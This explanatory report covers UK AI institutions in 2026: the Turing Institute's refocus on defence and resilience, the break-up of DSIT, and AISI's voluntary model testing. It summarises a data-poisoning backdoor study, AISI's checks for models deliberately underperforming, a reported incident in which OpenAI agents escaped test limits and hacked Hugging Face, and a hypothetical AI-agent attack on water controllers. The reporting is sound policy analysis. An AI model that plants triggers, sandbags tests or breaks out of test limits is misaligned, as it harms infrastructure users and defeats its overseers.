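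The first recommendation gave Kyle's policy the backing of UKRI, the Turing's funder. Kyle had urged the trustees to change course, but UKRI could link the change to the institute's grant. The recommendation also went further than what the Turing had promised in August and October 2025, which was more defence work alongside work on health and the environment.

The other four are about management, and they lend some support to Clement-Jones. Nine months after a minister had tried to fix the Turing by changing its focus, the panel still saw problems with governance and value for money, much as its predecessor had in 2024. The word "reinstating" implies that the institute once had outside scientific advice and let it lapse. That gap is odd for a research institute and more serious for one focused on defence, because fewer outsiders can read and criticise secret work. The proposal for board seats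 is harder to judge because UKRI did not say which stakeholders would get them. Seats for defence departments, unlike seats for universities, would bring the Turing closer to government.

UKRI gave the Turing and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to develop a plan and "critical success factors", which would then be assessed independently. Charlotte Deane, who leads on AI at UKRI, said it was prepared to make "difficult changes" where the national interest required them.

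### Williamson and the new research

The new chief executive, George Williamson, had run the government unit that builds devices for the UK's spy agencies, which closely matched the background Kyle had asked for. In October 2026 Williamson said that "national resilience" would be the Turing's main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting state-backed disinformation (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Resilience is broader than defence because it can include a hospital's computer system or a water company as well as an army.

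Williamson's main worry was dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's leading models. Williamson argued that political and commercial pressures could cut the UK off again, and that the UK should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He was less worried about AI wiping out humanity, and said he had not seen convincing evidence for the probabilities some people in the industry quote.

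The institute's defence research was growing by then. In April 2026 the Turing set up AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), a research centre for defence AI. In late summer the institute was still recruiting for its infrastructure mission, announced in October 2025. In a job notice that closed on 6 September, it described a programme that builds on its cyber centre and aims for a "fundamental shift" in the resilience of critical infrastructure, including older operational systems.

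These older systems are hard to secure. Power stations and waterworks rely on industrial controllers that open valves, start pumps and read sensors. Many have run for decades, and their designers assumed that nobody outside the site could reach them, so some will obey any command in the right format. Operators can't easily install security updates, because this may mean stopping the plant. The Turing wants to use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, to harden such systems. This means removing ways in before an attack, for example by closing unused connections, replacing default passwords or separating the controllers from the office network.

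This differs from the game-playing defenders the cyber centre trained earlier, which respond once an attacker is inside. In the CAGE contest, the defender lost one point for restoring a machine, but restarting the wrong controller in a real plant could cut off a town's water. An agent that proposes changes for an engineer to approve therefore seems much closer to practical use than one that acts alone, though the Turing would still have to show that the proposals are safe on equipment nobody wants to experiment with.

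The other new line of work is sovereign language modelling. On 23 October 2026 the Turing advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. Williamson admitted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers. A supplier can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but not one who already has the weights. The UK can get this protection without training its own model, because many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For defence and infrastructure, a British model would add full knowledge of the training data, which makes it easier to look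 for hidden flaws, and a team able to build the next model. A small model would still be less capable than the frontier models, so the dependence that worries Williamson would remain for the hardest tasks.

CETaS, the institute's policy centre, followed in November 2026 with a roadmap for AI sovereignty. By then the Turing was both advising on what sovereignty requires and hoping to build some of it, which is a reason to read its advice alongside that of people who do not stand to gain from the work.

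### How far the Turing had narrowed by late 2026

The Turing's stated priorities had changed several times in three and a half years:

| Date | Source | Priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | The Turing's strategy | Defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health, as equals |
| July 2025 | Kyle's letter | Defence, national security and sovereign capabilities |
| October 2025 | The Turing's new programme | Defence, national security, health and the environment |
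| April 2026 | UKRI's review | A single purpose, with national resilience, security and defence at its core |
| October 2026 | The Turing's job notices | Environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research |

The last row comes from The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*. Six months after UKRI's review, the institute was still presenting defence as one of several mission areas rather than its single purpose. The sovereign language post is part of fundamental research, outside the defence directorate.

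Health, one of the three equal challenges of 2023, no longer appears on the recruitment notice's list. It is also missing from the institute's undated description of itself on London Tech Week's *The Alan Turing Institute*, which puts sovereign AI and national resilience first and then names defence, infrastructure and the environment. A recruitment notice is weak evidence about research, and some health projects may well continue with outside money.

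Environmental research has probably lasted because it fits the new vocabulary better. Forecasts of storms and floods help a country cope with emergencies, so the Turing can count them as resilience, and UKRI's wording allows this. Whether UKRI accepts such a broad reading will probably depend on the plan due in September.

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" towards better value for money, and described the institute as on the right trajectory. This may be the independent assessment that UKRI had promised, which would fit its timing, two months after the deadline. But UKRI also uses "midterm review" for the exercise it completed in April, and assessing a plan differs from reviewing an institute, so the connection is unconfirmed. The Turing's value for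 money could also have improved and still fall short of satisfactory, the standard it missed in April.

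## Who does what by December 2026, and where the institutes overlap

Until July 2026 the technology secretary was responsible for both AISI and UKRI, the parent body of the Turing's main funder. Andy Burnham ended that arrangement in his first week as prime minister by abolishing DSIT.

### The break-up of DSIT

Burnham split DSIT's work among three departments. The Cabinet Office took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to the expanded business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Cyber security policy went to the culture department, according to a letter three ministers sent in September, which Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The ministers also admitted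 that they had not yet assigned a few policy areas to any department.

AISI now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The same office houses the AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes AI in public services. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as the taskforce's leader and Lord Vallance as its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister. As science minister in 2025, Vallance told Parliament that the Turing needed to become more focused.

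BIST almost certainly oversees UKRI now, and with it the public money that reaches the Turing through EPSRC. This is an inference from where the neighbouring responsibilities went. The Cabinet Office gave BIST the job of supporting innovation from "foundational research" onwards. McDonald (2026), the science minister at BIST, also confirmed in a letter to MPs that the department sponsors the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another research funder that used to belong to DSIT. (He was writing because Matt Clifford, the author of the Action Plan, had resigned as the agency's chair after taking a job at Anthropic.)

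The government justified the change by saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", so the departments that depend on them should run the policy. Dunlop called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government. Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, whereas three departments with wider briefs now have to coordinate, and the AI minister works across two of them. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, similarly worried that ministers might spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could manage it properly. But he also quoted a former Institute for Government director on DSIT's low morale and constant restructuring.

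The critics are probably right about AI policy in general, but AISI seems to have gained from the move. It is closer to the prime minister, and its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to him directly at the end of November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Jade Leung, formerly AISI's chief technology officer, is now both its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Turing has no comparable route into the Taskforce. Its money comes through EPSRC, UKRI and a department whose main concern is business.

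Parliament's oversight also became less clear. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that a business committee would take over scrutiny of BIST and its associated bodies, leaving the science committee with only the Government Office for Science. AISI is in neither committee's remit, but the business committee called it to give evidence in October.

### The October 2026 Budget

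The Budget of 28 October gave AISI an extra £120 million. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) put the whole AI package at £700 million.

But the same Budget cut departments' capital budgets by 1% from 2027-28 to 2029-30, on top of a 1% cut announced in June, to help pay for the Defence Investment Plan. Research and development counts as capital spending, as Coe (2026) pointed out in *The Budget*. Jonathan Reynolds, the BIST secretary, had already told MPs that part of the money for defence had to come from DSIT's former budget.

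These cuts won't necessarily affect the Turing, whose EPSRC award runs until March 2029. But they put it in an odd position, because EPSRC wants more defence research from it while the department that probably oversees EPSRC is giving up money for defence. The Turing may find it easier to argue for renewal of the award if it focuses on defence than if it also works on health and the environment.

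### The two institutes side by side

| | AISI | The Turing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Part of central government | Independent charity and company limited by guarantee |
| Overseeing department | Cabinet Office | None directly; BIST probably oversees its funder |
| Budget | £100 million at its start in 2023; an extra £120 million in the October 2026 Budget | Income of £49.0 million in 2024-25, including a core grant of £17.8 million |
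| Staff | Over 100 technical experts | 433 on average in 2024-25 |
| Main customers | Ministers, security officials and AI developers | Ministry of Defence, security agencies and research funders |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, when the developer agrees | No general arrangement announced |
| Typical output | Test results, risk reports and testing tools | Research papers, prototypes and policy studies |
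| Legal powers | None to compel a test or stop a release | None |

The staff figures are not directly comparable. AISI's figure, which Narayan (2026) gave in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, covers only technical experts, while the Turing's covers all staff and predates much of its restructuring. The AISI budget figures come from two separate announcements, and their sum is not an annual budget.

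The last row matters most because AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it consents. This lets the company bargain over the terms of the test, such as which version AISI sees, how long AISI has, and whether the safeguards are switched off. Once a model's weights are published, AISI can download and test it without the company's consent, but attackers can download it too.

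In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), followed a July incident in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was little progress since January 2025, when ministers said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing.

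In October Narayan told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but the government had no AI law it could use to enforce this. The next day MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

Leaving access voluntary has some advantages. Testers learn more when a developer's engineers help them, and a company forced by law to give access might hand over the model and little else. The most capable models also come from American companies, which could respond to a British law by releasing them later in Britain or not at all. But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has bad news to hide.

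In October AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Four months earlier Washington had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The Cabinet Office's wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that AISI now needs the cooperation of American officials as well as the companies' consent.

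### Does the division of labour hold?

Broadly, AISI measures what frontier models can do and how they fail, while the Turing builds and studies AI for people who defend the country or run its infrastructure. This division is inferred from what each institute does. No published document divides their duties, although the 2024 review panel had asked for the Turing's role to be defined.

**Cyber security** fits the rule fairly well. AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks, while the Turing's cyber centre trains programs to defend networks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AISI's tests, published in May 2026, showed that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend.

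The Turing's stronger competition in defence comes from government cyber projects. Two government pilots used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in official systems, and in October ministers decided to extend the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is also leading Cyber Shield, a long-term project with industry on AI-enabled defence. The Turing will have to show that its specialised defenders can do something that a commercial general-purpose model cannot do on the same network.

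The rule does not hold when the AI model itself is under attack. In October 2025 researchers from AISI, the Turing and Anthropic published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

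The study suggests that an attacker does not need to control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it, at least for this simple attack and models up to that size. Many people had assumed otherwise, which would have made large models harder to poison. Under the rule, AISI studies how models fail, yet members of the Turing's cyber centre helped write the study. They also have a practical interest in the answer, since the Turing wants to train its own language models.

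**Evaluation and assurance** overlap. An evaluation tests a model, whereas assurance is the evidence that a whole system, including its data, software and human operators, is good enough for a particular job. AISI mostly evaluates models. The Turing has worked on assurance, and in 2024 its policy centre, CETaS, proposed a way for national security bodies to check AI systems bought from outside suppliers. A ministry deciding whether to use a frontier model for intelligence analysis would need both, and it's unclear who would combine them. AISI is also moving closer to the Turing's work, since Narayan wants it to take a significant role in technical standards.

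**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The rule is of little use here because the same methods serve both institutes. AISI has looked inside models for signs that they are deliberately doing badly on a test. A Turing researcher could use similar tools to check a defence model for a hidden trigger like the one in the poisoning study. Both kinds of work require the same scarce skills.

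**Policy advice** from AISI and CETaS goes to different audiences. AISI advises from inside government. For example, it will supply evidence as ministers consider whether the rules for essential services need stronger protections against autonomous AI. CETaS mostly publishes its work, so outsiders can check and dispute it. That openness is valuable, although CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, which relies on the same government for much of its income.

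### LASR, the main formal link

Both institutes belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference in London in November 2024, with £8.22 million in initial government funding and an invitation to companies to contribute. Its other founding partners included GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. (LASR Labs, a London training programme for AI safety researchers, is unrelated.)

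LASR studies how hostile states and criminals might use AI and how to protect AI systems from attack. Both subjects involve measuring and building, which is presumably why the government wanted testers, academics and intelligence staff in one partnership. The partnership gives the institutes a place to cooperate but doesn't determine which of them should lead on a given problem. Its initial funding was also small, at less than half of the Turing's core grant for one year.

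Dstl also links the two institutes, though more loosely. It runs a defence AI research centre with the Turing and assesses frontier models with AISI, so it is well placed to notice when they duplicate each other's work.

### An attack on a water company

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the office network of a large English water company. From there the agent looks for a way into the old, poorly protected controllers that run the pumps and add chlorine.

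| Step | Who would act | Documented or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model's hacking ability before release | AISI, if the developer agrees | Documented |
| Research ways to protect old controllers | The Turing | Documented for infrastructure in general; inferred for water |
| Turn AISI's findings into advice for water companies | NCSC | Inferred from their joint work |
| Warn the company of suspicious activity | NCSC | Documented as a general service |
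| Report a serious disruption | The company, to the Drinking Water Inspectorate | Documented, in regulations dating from 2018 |
| Contain the attack and keep the water safe | The company, with technical help from the NCSC | Documented in general terms |
| Work out what the AI agent did and might do next | NCSC and AISI | Inferred; the two are still working out how to respond |

AISI's role comes first and involves the least direct contact with the plant. Its researchers have tested models on a simulated industrial control system, so they might well know beforehand that a model could carry out such an attack, but they would not know whether this company's controllers were exposed. If the attackers used a model with published weights, a warning from AISI could not stop them from using it.

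The Turing would probably have no role once the attack had started. It could help only through research, done years earlier, that led the company to harden its controllers. The company would have to hear about that research, trust it and pay for the work. A regulator could require the company to harden its controllers but the Turing cannot, which is one reason the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may matter more to the water company than either institute. Narayan's September statement named health, energy and transport, but not water, as examples of services the bill would protect, though the October measures covered utilities.

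Compliance would not guarantee safety. Narayan told Parliament that the organisations affected by the summer's AI incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions.

The reporting duty also has a gap. Under the 2018 regulations, a company must report an incident that significantly disrupts the service. If an engineer noticed the agent and disconnected it before it reached the pumps, the company might not have to tell anyone, although other water companies with the same controllers would badly want to know. In October the government said it would look at how to identify and report such near misses, but it has not yet settled the details.

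The last step is the least settled. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The Defence Investment Plan set aside £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving agents.

The NCSC would be the natural leader in the water case because it has long experience of helping organisations under attack. AISI knows more about how the models behave, and has also learned from its own failure in one of the summer's incidents, which happened during its testing with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and is now tightening its controls with advice from the NCSC.
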